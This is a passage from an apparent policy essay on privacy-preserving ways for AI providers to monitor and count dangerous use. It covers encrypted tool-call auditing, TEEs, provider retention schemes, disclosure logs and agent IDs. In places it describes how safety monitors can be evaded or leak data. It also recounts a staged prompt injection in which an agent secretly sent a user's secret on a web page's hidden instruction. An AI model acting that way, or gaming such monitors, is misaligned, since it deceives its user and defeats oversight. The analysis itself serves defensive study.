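*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this obstacle by encrypting only a small part of the work. Its system, SealCall, lets an outside auditor check an AI agent's tool calls before the agent carries them out. In one example, an office agent may read its company's internal price lists but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To check an email against that rule, the auditor needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the message and the source of its contents. Sending all this to the auditor would reveal the company's costs and customers.

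In SealCall, a trusted program on the user's side, the controller, reads the text. It shortens the history, turns it into a list of numbers (256 in the version Luo and colleagues timed) and encrypts the list with a key that stays with the controller. The auditor's server compares the encrypted list with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns 16 encrypted similarity scores. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest is above a threshold. The auditor's server learns neither the text nor the verdict.

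Luo and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,252 tool calls from public collections, 535 of them unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe calls it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.840 out of 1. At that setting it blocked 11% of the safe calls. Another setting, meant to block no more than 10% of safe calls, blocked 15% and caught 82% of the unsafe ones. An ordinary linear classifier given the same information scored 0.913 and ran faster under encryption.

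In all 760 comparisons, the encrypted calculation led to the same decision as the unencrypted one, so the errors came from compressing the text into numbers and from the scoring method. Luo and colleagues also wrote 80 scenarios in which only a detail, such as the authorised recipient or purpose, made the call safe or unsafe. They presented the safe and unsafe cases each in two wordings, and SealCall didn't get all four versions right in any scenario. That is a serious weakness, and it is discouraging for the quotation example, which depends on who may receive what.

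Each encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds, roughly 9,000 times as long as the 19 millionths of a second or so it took without encryption. A full check, including preparation but not network delays, took 0.663 seconds on average. Most of that time went to converting text into numbers on the user's side. This delay could be acceptable for an agent that sends an email, but it would noticeably slow one that makes hundreds of quick tool calls.

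SealCall doesn't count anything. The controller could report its verdicts through secure aggregation, but then the count would depend on software that the user runs, as it does with a classifier on a phone. The error rates are also far too high for rare events. If 15% of harmless interactions were flagged, the 10 million in the worked example would produce about 1.5 million false flags, and fewer than one flag in 18,000 would be correct.

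SealCall hides the text only from the auditor. If the agent's model runs on an ordinary hosted service, the service's provider still receives the instructions and files. Luo and colleagues also assume that the auditor performs the agreed calculation. A dishonest auditor could return an encrypted false score, and the controller could not detect it.

### Splitting the text between two servers

Another approach splits a secret between two servers. Suppose a user wants to hide the number 20, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. She sends 57 to one server and 63 to the other. Each number looks random by itself, but they add up to 120, which becomes 20. If she also splits 30 into 81 and 49, each server can add its own two pieces, giving 38 and 12. Those add up to 50, the correct sum, and neither server saw 20 or 30.

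Addition is easy to do this way, but comparisons are harder. Neither server can tell from its own piece whether the hidden number is above 40, so they have to exchange disguised messages and use one-time keys prepared in advance. A language model needs a huge number of such steps. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, made them faster and measured what remained, for inputs of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words:

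| Model | Time | Data exchanged by the servers | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.15 seconds | 0.89 GB | 13.7 GB |
| BERT-large | 3.0 seconds | 2.4 GB | 37.1 GB |
| GPT-2 | 1.07 seconds | 0.78 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 5.1 seconds | 3.9 GB | 65.7 GB |

These models are small and old, but BERT is often used to sort text into categories, so the first row is relevant to counting. Classifying 10 million short interactions with BERT-base would take about 133 days on one pair of graphics cards, or about a month on five pairs. The servers would exchange about 9 million gigabytes of data and use up 137 million gigabytes of keys. Longer texts take more time. Classifying a single 512-token text took 5.3 seconds, and conversations with agents can be far longer than 512 tokens.

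The protection fails if the servers cooperate, so two independent organisations should run them, probably in different places. Ma and colleagues estimate BERT-base would then take about 10 seconds over a long-distance connection. They also assume a separate dealer prepares the one-time keys, and the dealer must not cooperate with either server.

Their paper doesn't discuss statistics, but its method would suit an anonymous count well. Each server would end up with half of every label. It could add up its halves, add noise, and combine only that total with the other server's. No machine would hold a readable conversation or label. In the setting Ma and colleagues study, however, the model's weights are usually public, so attackers could test the classifier on their own computers, as scammers can with WhatsApp's.

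Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make abuse harder to monitor when monitoring depends on seeing what users ask. They suggest access controls, rate limits and output checks at authorised points where the system already reveals the outputs.

### Independent reviews

Meta commissioned two outside security reviews of WhatsApp's system. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from the security company Trail of Bits. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and found strong privacy protection with some critical dependencies. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rated eight of its findings as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational.

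Some of the most serious problems concerned attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that the servers loaded some configuration data that the measurement didn't cover. An insider could have used that data to change how the system behaved, and the phone would still have seen a valid attestation. The phone also accepted the server's own claim about which security updates it had installed. The attestation report contained nothing unique to each connection, so someone who broke into the system once could have copied the report and used it to impersonate the service from then on.

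Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in the implementation, not in the idea of a TEE, but it expected other companies to make similar mistakes. The review is reassuring about WhatsApp's system as launched, but it shows that a phone's successful check can prove less than it seems to.

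Anderson and colleagues at NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which runs larger models in Google's cloud for features on people's phones. It is a different system from the one behind Recorder's statistics. The reviewers spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 on the public summary, and didn't examine the AMD platform or the phone apps. They found that the timing of requests through the relay that hides users' internet addresses might identify someone under particular conditions. They rated this weakness hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes it harder still.

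The reviewers couldn't check everything themselves. For example, they wanted to know whether a crash would expose users' text, but they didn't have permission to look at Google's internal tools. Instead, a Google team crashed the programs while the reviewers watched on a shared screen and saw that the crashes produced no memory dumps. The reviewers had to rely on Google for the claim that error logs never contain private data.

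They found that, overall, users are well protected from rogue employees but not from Google "as a whole organization". Google makes the AI chips and runs the central system that decides which programs are genuine, so it could authorise a modified program that copied the text elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues considered this unavoidable with present technology. When they wrote, Google published hashes of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

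### What users still have to trust

The first party that must be trusted is the processor's maker, because whoever controls the secrets behind its certificates can forge an attestation. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the company collecting the statistics are independent and don't cooperate. This is reasonable for Recorder, which uses AMD's processors, but not for Private AI Compute, because Google designs the chips that run the models.

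People with physical access to a machine can defeat some of the chip's protections, so companies also need locked rooms and control over which processors they accept. Other attacks use side channels, which are clues such as timing, memory-access patterns and the length of an encrypted file. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* reports that Google's own platform had several side channels that an insider could hypothetically use to get around differential privacy. Noise can mitigate two of them, and the platform's open-source library already includes one of those defences. If an insider could learn the label of one user's upload from a side channel, noise on the published total wouldn't protect that user.

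A measurement shows which program is running, but someone has to read the program to know what it does. Google publishes the source code and lets anyone rebuild the program to check that the hashes match. Most users will never do this, so their protection depends on a few experts continuing to inspect the code and on the public log making changes visible.

Attestation could also help a regulator, since a duty to report gives companies a reason to detect less, as noted earlier. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that sealed software run every request through safety classifiers and write an audit log. An outside auditor could verify from the attestation that this software was running, without seeing anyone's data. If the provider switched to a weaker classifier, the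 software's measurement would change, provided that the measurement covered the classifier's weights and instructions.

The biggest gap, which her essay also identifies, is that an attestation describes one program on one machine, and the operator can run a second, unmonitored program on the same machine or another. A provider could attest that 99 servers counted correctly while a hundredth served customers who didn't want to be counted. To rule this out, a regulator would have to account for all of the provider's computing capacity, perhaps from electricity use or network traffic. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware an even larger problem, especially between governments that suspect each other.

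### Is the text still inspected?

In all of these designs, some program still labels each conversation. The designs differ in which machine handles the readable text and who could misuse it.

| Design | Where the text is readable | Who could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Recorder statistics | The user's phone and a sealed AMD processor | An insider who exploits a side channel, or Google and AMD together |
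| Google's Private AI Compute | The user's phone and sealed hardware in Google's cloud | Google, if it decided to |
| SealCall | The user's controller and the agent's own model | Whoever controls either of them |
| Two-server inference | The user's device | The two servers together, or the key dealer with one of them |

Private AI Compute already inspects content inside sealed hardware. Anderson and colleagues report that a sealed "AI Safety" program checks the model's reply for compliance with Google's policies and for copyrighted material. Google's staff don't see the reply. Adding a counter there would be a small technical change, and its totals could leave the sealed area with noise added, as Recorder's do.

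Sealed hardware and encryption can keep the provider's staff from reading conversations, but the provider still writes the program that reads them and chooses what it looks for. Two-server inference goes furthest, because neither server reads the conversation in any ordinary sense. Even then, someone decides which conversations count as dangerous, and each user's conversation adds 0 or 1 to the total. These methods remove most of the risk for a user who worries about leaks, warrants or curious employees, but they don't help someone who objects to the count itself, like the man whose translator counted letters about smuggling.

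## What do providers still learn when they give up reading conversations?

In 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a design that stops the company's staff from reading some customers' conversations. Meta's Incognito Chat hides a chat from Meta even while the model is answering. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards now let business customers keep the copy that safety software examines afterwards. All three companies still run software that classifies the text.

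| | Incognito Chat (Meta) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy kept after the reply | None | In the customer's storage, or encrypted in OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The phone and the sealed hardware, for one request | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| What reads the text | The model and safety classifiers, in sealed hardware | OpenAI's automated review | Anthropic's automated review |
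| What the provider's staff see | That someone made a request | The category and severity of each alert | Anthropic hasn't said |
| Who looks into alerts | Nobody | The customer, while OpenAI sees only the signal | The customer |
| Who can use it | People with WhatsApp or the Meta AI app | Approved business customers | Eligible business customers |
| Exceptions | Chats that users report | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | None announced |

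### Safety checks inside Meta's sealed hardware

WhatsApp encrypts messages between its users end to end, but questions to Meta AI, the assistant built into the app, used to reach Meta's servers in readable form. Incognito Chat, announced on 13 May 2026, is meant to prevent this. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that it uses the same sealed hardware as WhatsApp's message summaries. The phone and the sealed hardware agree on a temporary key. Meta's Muse Spark model reads the message and writes its reply inside that hardware, which erases the data after each request. The chat disappears when the user leaves it.

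Users can't upload images, so Meta has no pictures to check for child abuse. When the assistant searches the web, it sends search terms based on the chat to a search engine. Meta says it doesn't link these searches to the user, who can turn them off.

Meta has trained the model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers in the sealed area can also trigger a refusal. The refusal travels to the phone encrypted, so Meta never learns of it. Christakis and Swire name three safety tools for this, but the Meta page they cite is about Llama 3, an older family of models. One of the three, CyberSec Eval 2, tests models rather than filtering live conversations, so it is uncertain which classifiers run alongside Muse Spark. If any do, the sealed area already computes the label f(x) that telemetry needs, then discards it.

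Christakis and Swire also write that Meta temporarily blocks people who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards, and that this can happen entirely inside the sealed area. They don't explain how the system detects repeated attempts when it erases its data after each request. The phone probably resends the chat so far, in which case users could clear their record by starting a new chat, and the system would miss dangerous use spread over several sessions.

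### What Meta gives up

Meta's staff can read an Incognito chat only if the user reports it. If the Tumbler Ridge killer had used Incognito Chat, Meta would have had no suspicious account to find, ban or report. Christakis and Swire expect companies with such designs to report fewer people to the authorities. Outsiders who check how a company decides whom to report would also have to work without the conversations.

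Meta may benefit legally from having no record of what its users discussed, because lawsuits against chatbot companies generally argue that the company knew, or should have known, what its product might do. Christakis and Swire think plaintiffs could still argue that Meta should have known enough to act, and that the question would become how well it designed its classifiers and refusals. That seems right, since Meta still makes the model that gives the answers, and a court may have little sympathy for a company that chose not to see its users' conversations.

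Police and child-protection groups will probably object to encrypted AI conversations, as they have to encrypted messaging. Christakis and Swire consider whether the two debates are the same. In messaging, a government asks a company to expose what two other people wrote, whereas here it would ask the company to stay able to read what people say to the company's own product. But in both cases a company has chosen encryption, its users have accepted it, and unencrypted services remain available.

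Swire has long argued that police have plenty of other evidence, such as location records, metadata and cloud backups. That argument is reasonable for investigators, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants statistics, because location records don't show how many people asked a chatbot about pathogens.

### OpenAI's three arrangements

OpenAI planned Private Safety Processing to compare zero-retention customers' related interactions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans are outside the scheme. When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI says it can use this signal to decide whether to act against the customer, but that its staff still don't see the content.

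The terms in OpenAI's developer documentation, as of late November, are more complicated than the August announcement. A customer with zero retention could end up under any of these arrangements:

- Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing, in which the customer sets up its own storage.
- Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No employee reviews it "unless required by applicable law".
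- Safety Retention, in which OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and employees may read it.

In August, OpenAI presented storage on its own infrastructure as an option it was developing. Under the documented terms, it can also impose such storage by notifying a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero retention. It can impose Safety Retention the same way if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. So for a customer on the first arrangement, the promise that nobody at OpenAI will read its text lasts only until OpenAI gives notice.

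The exception for child sexual abuse material applies under all these terms. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it.

The customer's control of the keys also gives only limited protection. OpenAI describes a general service in which it creates a data key for a customer's content and the customer's cloud account manages a master key. In systems like this, the master key locks the data key, and the provider's software has to send a request to the customer's cloud to unlock it before reading the content. The customer can record or refuse these requests. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention Private Safety Processing, but any ordinary program that reviews encrypted text has to decrypt it first. During the review, the customer depends on OpenAI's internal controls to keep employees from seeing the text.

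OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain where the reviewing program runs when the text is in the customer's storage. If it runs on OpenAI's servers, the text has to go back there for every review. The announcement also doesn't list the alert categories or state how far back the program looks and how often it is wrong.

The rollout began in September, but by 28 November only a small group of companies had access and OpenAI had given no date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

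With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's servers still handle readable text while the model is answering. A separate OpenAI product, Private Inference, covers that stage using sealed hardware. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a few customers on 25 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI hadn't published a price.

### Anthropic's version

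Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, after business customers objected to its 30-day retention rule. The retained text goes into the customer's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen customer login details. It sends any flags to the customer.

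Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it consulted more than 100 customers. Many wanted a person to check the flags but insisted that their own employees do it, because regulations limit who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company that chose only its own storage would apparently still let Anthropic's reviewers open flagged text.

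Eight members of a group that represents large US banks' security chiefs helped set the requirements. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to know who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. Anthropic has answered the questions about data and keys but is vaguer about human review. The phrase "no Anthropic human review required" leaves room for review in some circumstances, which the announcement doesn't list.

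Anthropic also doesn't explain whether it receives a copy of each flag. It probably still learns something from its real-time classifiers, since it has given no sign that it will switch them off for customers who move to the new system. The announcement doesn't mention child abuse images either, but Anthropic is also legally required to report them.

Anthropic had hoped to make the system widely available in the autumn. By 28 November it had opened a test version to enterprise customers, according to the iXBT article. On its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the company says it will check each organisation's eligibility and doesn't guarantee access.

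In August, before this announcement, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research compared the two companies' approaches in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor the alert. Anthropic's new system also leaves the case with the customer.

### Alerts and counts

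Suppose Private Safety Processing flags a drug company. OpenAI then has a record with the company's name, the category "biological weapons" and the severity "high". It doesn't have the text, but it knows which customer to suspect. A monthly total of, say, 412 alerts would identify nobody. Each alert is a finding about one customer, so it shouldn't be described as aggregate data.

An alert names a customer, which may have 50,000 employees, so it doesn't necessarily identify one person. But if the customer is a start-up with one founder, it does. Police could demand the alert records from OpenAI, then go to the customer for the text of the conversations.

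The noise that protects published totals doesn't help with alerts. An alert is useful because it is accurate about a particular customer, so enough noise to hide whether that customer caused it would also make it useless for stopping an attack.

A short signal can still reveal a lot when a provider receives many of them. Suppose there are eight categories and three levels of severity. Including "no alert", each review has 25 possible results and can carry at most

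log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 bits

of information. Over 1,000 reviews that is about 4,600 bits, or enough for roughly 100 words of text. This worst case assumes that someone built the reviewing program to smuggle text out. But an honest program could also give something away. For example, a series of increasingly severe biology alerts might show that a drug company had started a new project.

OpenAI published a technical white paper on the system on 22 September 2026. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) write in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that OpenAI limits each review to predefined, bounded signals, but that the total disclosed over many reviews remains an open issue.

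### What each company would need to publish counts

OpenAI could produce a count most easily, because it already receives the alerts. It would also have to publish how many interactions the software reviewed, how it defines each category and how often the software is wrong. The count would use a different unit from the invented March report, because the software might raise a single alert for the 300 jailbreak attempts in the earlier example. A count of alerts would probably measure the number of attacks better, but nobody could compare it with a count of requests.

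With so few companies enrolled, the total could expose one of them. Suppose each company could add at most five alerts a month, and OpenAI protected whole companies at ε = 1. The noise would have a scale of 5, and the published figure would usually fall within 15 of the true one. If there were only a handful of alerts, the noise would hide almost everything. OpenAI could add the alerts to figures from consumer ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users and whose conversations its software can already examine.

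If OpenAI wanted only a count, the customers' systems could report through secure aggregation, but OpenAI would then not know which customer to cut off.

To count dangerous use in Incognito Chat, Meta would have to let a label leave the sealed area that handles the chat. A second sealed program could add up the labels and release a noisy total, much as Scam Alert does for its warnings. Limiting each person's effect on the count would be difficult because the system hides who is asking. The phone could keep a personal tally, but this would have the usual weaknesses of on-device counting. Meta would also have to publish the changed program, and users who chose the mode for its secrecy might dislike the change.

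Anthropic's design could produce the best figures, because the customer has both the flag and the text. The customer's own staff, whom it already trusts with the material, can decide which flags are right. Customers could then submit their counts of flags and confirmed cases through secure aggregation. If the totals were 1,000 and 60, a regulator would learn that about 6% of flags were correct, without anyone outside those companies having read a conversation. This would solve much of the earlier problem of checking for false positives, but it would still miss any dangerous use that the software hadn't flagged. Customers would also have reason to confirm too few cases, since each one might be an embarrassing story about an employee.

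### Logging every disclosure

Shiina and colleagues, who work at a company called Acompany, propose a way for users to check what a provider has learned. Their system, CORDE, runs an AI agent in sealed hardware and follows a rule they call "confine or declare". Information that comes from a user stays inside unless the system first records what it is about to send, to whom and why. For a web search, this works as follows:

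1. The agent sends the exact search query, the recipient and the reason to a ledger, which is a separate program in its own sealed area.
2. The ledger stores the record, gives it the next number in that user's sequence and confirms that it has done so.
3. The agent sends the query to the search engine.

The user can later ask for her records. The ledger signs a statement of the latest record number, n, so she can tell if any record from 1 to n is missing. The signature also shows that this is the same ledger the agent wrote to, so the provider can't keep a full log in private and show her a shorter one.

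Shiina and colleagues measured how much the log slowed an agent on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of exercises in which an agent uses imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. Recording the disclosures took about 0.8 seconds per task (0.52%), spread over roughly 19 calls to outside services. These percentages are small because the model is slow, and the log would add about 5% if a faster model finished the same tasks in 15 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a record in the log.

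CORDE doesn't prevent a disclosure or judge whether it is justified. A provider could hide information in an innocent-looking message, but Shiina and colleagues assume it won't, because the record would remain for someone to examine later. Users would also have to read their logs, which most people probably wouldn't do, though a bank's security team might.

Combined with Private Safety Processing, CORDE would record every alert before OpenAI received it, and the customer could check that the signals were as limited as OpenAI had promised. It wouldn't limit the total amount disclosed.

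It also doesn't yet fit telemetry, because it handles each user's data separately and doesn't cover combining data across users. A designer could extend it to log each contribution to a count, so that a user might see that she had added 1 to "biological weapons" in March. This would be unusually open, but it would also help someone planning an attack, who could reword his question until the log showed 0.

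### False alarms and appeals

False alarms do the least harm in Incognito Chat. If a classifier wrongly refuses a novelist's question about poison, she can reword it or try another chatbot. Meta doesn't know about the refusal, so it can't report her to the police. If she wants Meta to correct the mistake, she has to report the chat and give up its secrecy.

A false alarm in Private Safety Processing is more serious because OpenAI can act on it. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal. Gogia thinks zero retention has only moved the work of investigating to the customer. The customers who most need the privacy may also be the least able to appeal. For example, a law firm defending an accused hacker might trigger an alert about cyberattacks but be unable to show anyone the documents that would clear it.

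Suppose OpenAI receives the same high-severity cyberattack alert about two customers. One is a security company that tests its clients' systems with their permission, and the other is a front for criminals. Both tell OpenAI that the alert is a mistake. Neither sends evidence, which the security company may have promised its clients to keep secret. OpenAI can't tell from the alert's category and severity which customer is legitimate. It could move both to Safety Retention and have people read what they write next, but it has to notify them in writing first, which would warn the criminals.

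Enterprise Frontier Safeguards avoids some of these disputes by leaving the decision to the customer. This makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's password or an employee is misusing the service, because the customer also wants to stop the misuse. It doesn't work if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's eligibility check should make that less likely, though it will be harder to apply as the system opens to more companies.

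CORDE offers another way to investigate. In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling her. She found the disclosure in her log and sent the provider a summary that left out the secret. A second agent then read the saved conversation inside the sealed hardware, traced the leak to the web page and wrote a report that also left out the secret. CORDE logged the report before the provider received it.

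A provider could use the same method for appeals by asking a sealed agent whether a flagged customer had permission for the flagged activity. This is the most promising answer to the law firm's problem, but the only evidence for it is one staged example. The investigating model might make the same mistake as the classifier. An attacker who expected an investigation could also put a forged letter of permission in the conversation.

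A provider can't work out from appeals how accurate its alerts are. Suppose customers appeal 50 of 1,000 alerts and 45 of the appeals succeed. The provider knows that at least 45 alerts were wrong, but the other 950 may include hundreds of mistakes that customers didn't bother to dispute, especially if nothing happened to their accounts. Appeals also don't reveal dangerous use that the software missed.

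## How should provider inspection be weighed against giving every agent an identity?

Giving agents identities avoids the provider inspection that telemetry depends on, but it links people to what their agents do. How serious that is depends on who can see the link, which varies widely between proposals.

### IDs for chat sessions

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user. The ID combines a unique string with any facts about the session that might help the people or services dealing with it. For a basic version, they suggest a document describing the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

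The operator of a website that such an agent visits would learn which system the site is dealing with and could recognise the session again, but wouldn't learn the user's name. The provider could match the session to an account if it kept a record of both.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a scam in which a user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different providers, and has each of them make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. After victims complain, the police follow the links between IDs back to the original agent, and the providers identify the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could often identify the user from internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also avoid IDs by running his own agents or picking a provider that doesn't issue them, unless the telephone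 company refused to connect agents without IDs.

Nobody has to read a conversation to issue an ID like this, but two optional features would require it. The first is certification that no attacker slipped hidden instructions into the session, for which an auditor would have to see the whole history. The second is detecting when a user breaks the link between two sessions by copying text from one to the other by hand, for which the provider would have to compare what people typed. Chan and colleagues think such invasive checks may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

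They recommend limited experiments, mainly with agents that make large payments or contact people, and they want services to remain open to agents without IDs. Giving every agent an identity goes much further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to that. Its "traceable identity" principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that expire and that an agent can't pass on, so that people can establish which agent did what and on whose behalf.

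### Linking the agent to a person

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one service with an account from another. A user signs in with an identity provider such as Google, registers her agent there and signs a delegation token that sets out what the agent may do. When the agent tries to buy a plane ticket, the airline can check that a real user authorised it and that the purchase is within the limits she set. The token may also include a summary of the agent's goal, from which the airline would learn something about the user's instructions.

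The identity provider could learn far more than the airline. It handles every sign-in, so it could follow one agent across many services and build a detailed profile of the person behind it. South and colleagues suggest giving a person a different pseudonym at each service, or using digital certificates that the user holds and can show in part, though both would add complexity.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes "partial identifiers", such as a hash of a model's weights or a version label, that are the same for every agent built from the same release. A bank that logged the hash could count visits by agents using a particular model, but couldn't tell those agents apart.

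### China's divided record

China has built a system that hides the responsible person from every business the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it from the inside, since they work for a technology company and for state bodies, some of which run parts of it. In July 2026 they expected a public launch in the third quarter. It works as follows:

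1. The person passes a face check with an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service confirms to the State Information Center, a separate government body, that the person is real, and sends it a reference number in place of a name.
2. The person registers an agent with the Center, which issues a credential showing that a verified person is responsible for it.
3. When a service demands proof, the agent generates a fresh one from the credential. The service learns that somebody is responsible, without learning who, and keeps a record of the proof.
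4. To trace the agent, a legal authority makes the Center hand over the reference number, then makes the ministry match it to a name.

The ministry knows only the person and the Center knows only the agent, so a thief who broke into one of them would get half of the link. But both answer to the same state, and no technical barrier would stop an improper request to both. The system doesn't notify the person traced, and no overseer can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check a whole trace. He and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the anonymity conditional.

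The scheme has gaps even when everyone follows the rules. A criminal can pay someone else to register his agent, and sub-agents that share their parent's key can't be told apart from it. Registration was voluntary when He et al. wrote, but services can refuse agents that lack proof, so the pressure to register grows as more services do so.

This is nearly the reverse of telemetry, in which a provider reads the conversations and gives an agency counts without names. The Chinese system withholds names from companies but lets the state find them. He et al. suggest choosing an identity scheme by asking whether a person has more to fear from companies or from the state. Where courts can't restrain the state, they advise against setting up a system like this one. The same question helps in comparing identity with telemetry, although the state can also get a provider's records with a warrant, as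 an earlier section explained.

| Scheme | What an outside service sees | Who can find the person | Does anyone have to read content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session IDs (Chan and colleagues) | The AI system and the session | The provider, from its account records | No, unless an auditor certifies the session |
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | That the agent acts for a user, and within what limits | The identity provider, and any service that receives the user's details | No, though the token may summarise the agent's goal |
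| Partial identifiers | The model or version | Nobody, from the identifier alone | No |
| China's national system | A stable name for the agent, and proof that a verified person is responsible | A legal authority that compels both agencies | No |

He and colleagues also argue that watching an agent, however closely, doesn't give its victim anyone to sue, because that requires a reliable way to trace a harmful action to a particular person. This is a strong argument against relying on counts alone to deal with fraud. It is weaker for a biological attack, where a lawsuit afterwards would do little good and a rising count might have given some warning.

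According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), agent-identity frameworks were at an early stage in November 2025, and it was too soon to judge whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

### The right to speak anonymously

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "concerned parents and taxpayers", and the state's elections commission fined her $100 for distributing unsigned campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the Ohio law by seven votes to two. Ohio argued that it needed names to catch fraud and libel, but the court found that the state could already punish falsehoods directly and couldn't ban anonymous leaflets generally to make enforcement easier.

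A law requiring an ID on every agent would raise the same problem whenever someone used an agent to publish an opinion. If a parent asked an agent to post criticism of a school board, the ID would identify the parent as the author, as Ohio wanted the signature to do. China's design would hide the parent's identity from neighbours but not from officials, and the court recognised that an author may fear retaliation from either, as well as from employers.

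The right has limits. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010) the court held that states may generally disclose who signed a referendum petition. A rule covering only agents that move large sums or place phone calls would be much easier to defend than a rule for every agent, because banks already have to verify their customers' identities and a payment isn't speech in the way a leaflet is.

Civil-liberties groups have fought identification rules for decades. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union represented McIntyre, and in 1997 the organisation won an injunction against a Georgia law that restricted the use of false names online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to early versions of a 2018 California bill that would have required automated accounts to disclose that they were bots. It feared that people wrongly accused of being bots would have to reveal who they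 were to prove otherwise. The final law covers only bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote. The same objection applies to agent IDs if a website can distinguish a person from an agent without an ID only by asking the person for identification.

Anonymous agents can also protect customers from discrimination. According to *Private Again* (2026), an agent can browse, pay and leave reviews for someone without revealing whom it represents, so a retailer lacks the information it would need to discriminate against that customer. Requiring every agent to have an identity could remove this protection. However, the article notes that anonymity also removes the evidence a victim of discrimination would need in court.

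Even an ID without a name can expose its user. Chan and colleagues compare such IDs to the cookies that track people across websites, since companies could record where an agent has been and try to influence its purchases or its user's vote. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Misuse of a stolen ID could be traced to an innocent person.

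Telemetry avoids most of these objections because no label travels with the agent, but it raises a different one. McIntyre wanted strangers to read her leaflet and withheld only her name. Under telemetry, a program would read the drafts she never meant to distribute.

### Three ways to count the inspection

How telemetry compares with identity depends on how much of the provider's reading one counts against telemetry. Suppose the provider in the invented March report handled 180 million interactions on a consumer chatbot, 15 million for businesses with zero data retention, and 5 million on an assistant in sealed hardware. Classifiers already examine all of them, but the sealed assistant's classifiers discard their labels, and nobody at the company can see its text.

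Suppose a law now requires the provider to report a count. The provider can either add a sealed counter to the private assistant or close the assistant. If it closes the assistant, 4 million of the conversations move to the ordinary chatbot and 1 million never take place.

| What is charged to telemetry | Provider adds a sealed counter | Provider closes the private assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All inspection | 200 million | 199 million |
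| Only new inspection in services that continue | 0 | 0 |
| New inspection plus conversations in services that close | 0 | 5 million |

The argument for attributing all the inspection to telemetry is that dangerous uses can't be counted without it. A legal duty would also change the nature of the reading, because a company can drop a practice it chose but not one the law requires. This matters in American courts too, which may treat a compelled search as the government's own.

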